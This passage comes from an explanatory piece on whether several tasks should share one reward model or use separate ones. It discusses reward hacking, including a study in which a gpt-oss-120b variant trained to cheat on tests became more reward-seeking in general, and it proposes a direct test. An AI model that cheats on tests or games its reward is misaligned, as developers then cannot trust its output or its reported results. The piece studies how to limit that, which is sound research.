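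Real faults are unlikely to be independent. Dedicated models often start from the same base model and learn from the same labellers, so all ten might favour long answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models for one task reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

Separate reward models also don't contain the damage when they all train one policy. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests for reward. On average, behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. The researchers take this to suggest that learning to cheat may make a model more reward-seeking in general. If so, a fault in one task's reward model could teach the policy a habit that it carries into other tasks. Training a separate policy for each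 task would contain the damage better, but the developer would have to run several policies.

*Visual-ERM* comes closest to testing a shared reward model under optimisation. Its shared model produced a slightly better policy for tables than its tables-only model did. This favours sharing for closely related tasks, but the comparison uses final scores and doesn't trace a shared fault across tasks. *DMoERM* found that its roleplay expert was harder to exploit than ensembles of ordinary models, but didn't compare the expert with a conditioned model. A direct test would train policies on the child's and the examiner's standards, once with a conditioned reward model and once with two dedicated ones built from the same data. Training would continue past the point where quality peaks, and a judge not used in training would assess the results. None of these studies ran such a test, so the balance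 between shared and separate faults is still unsettled.
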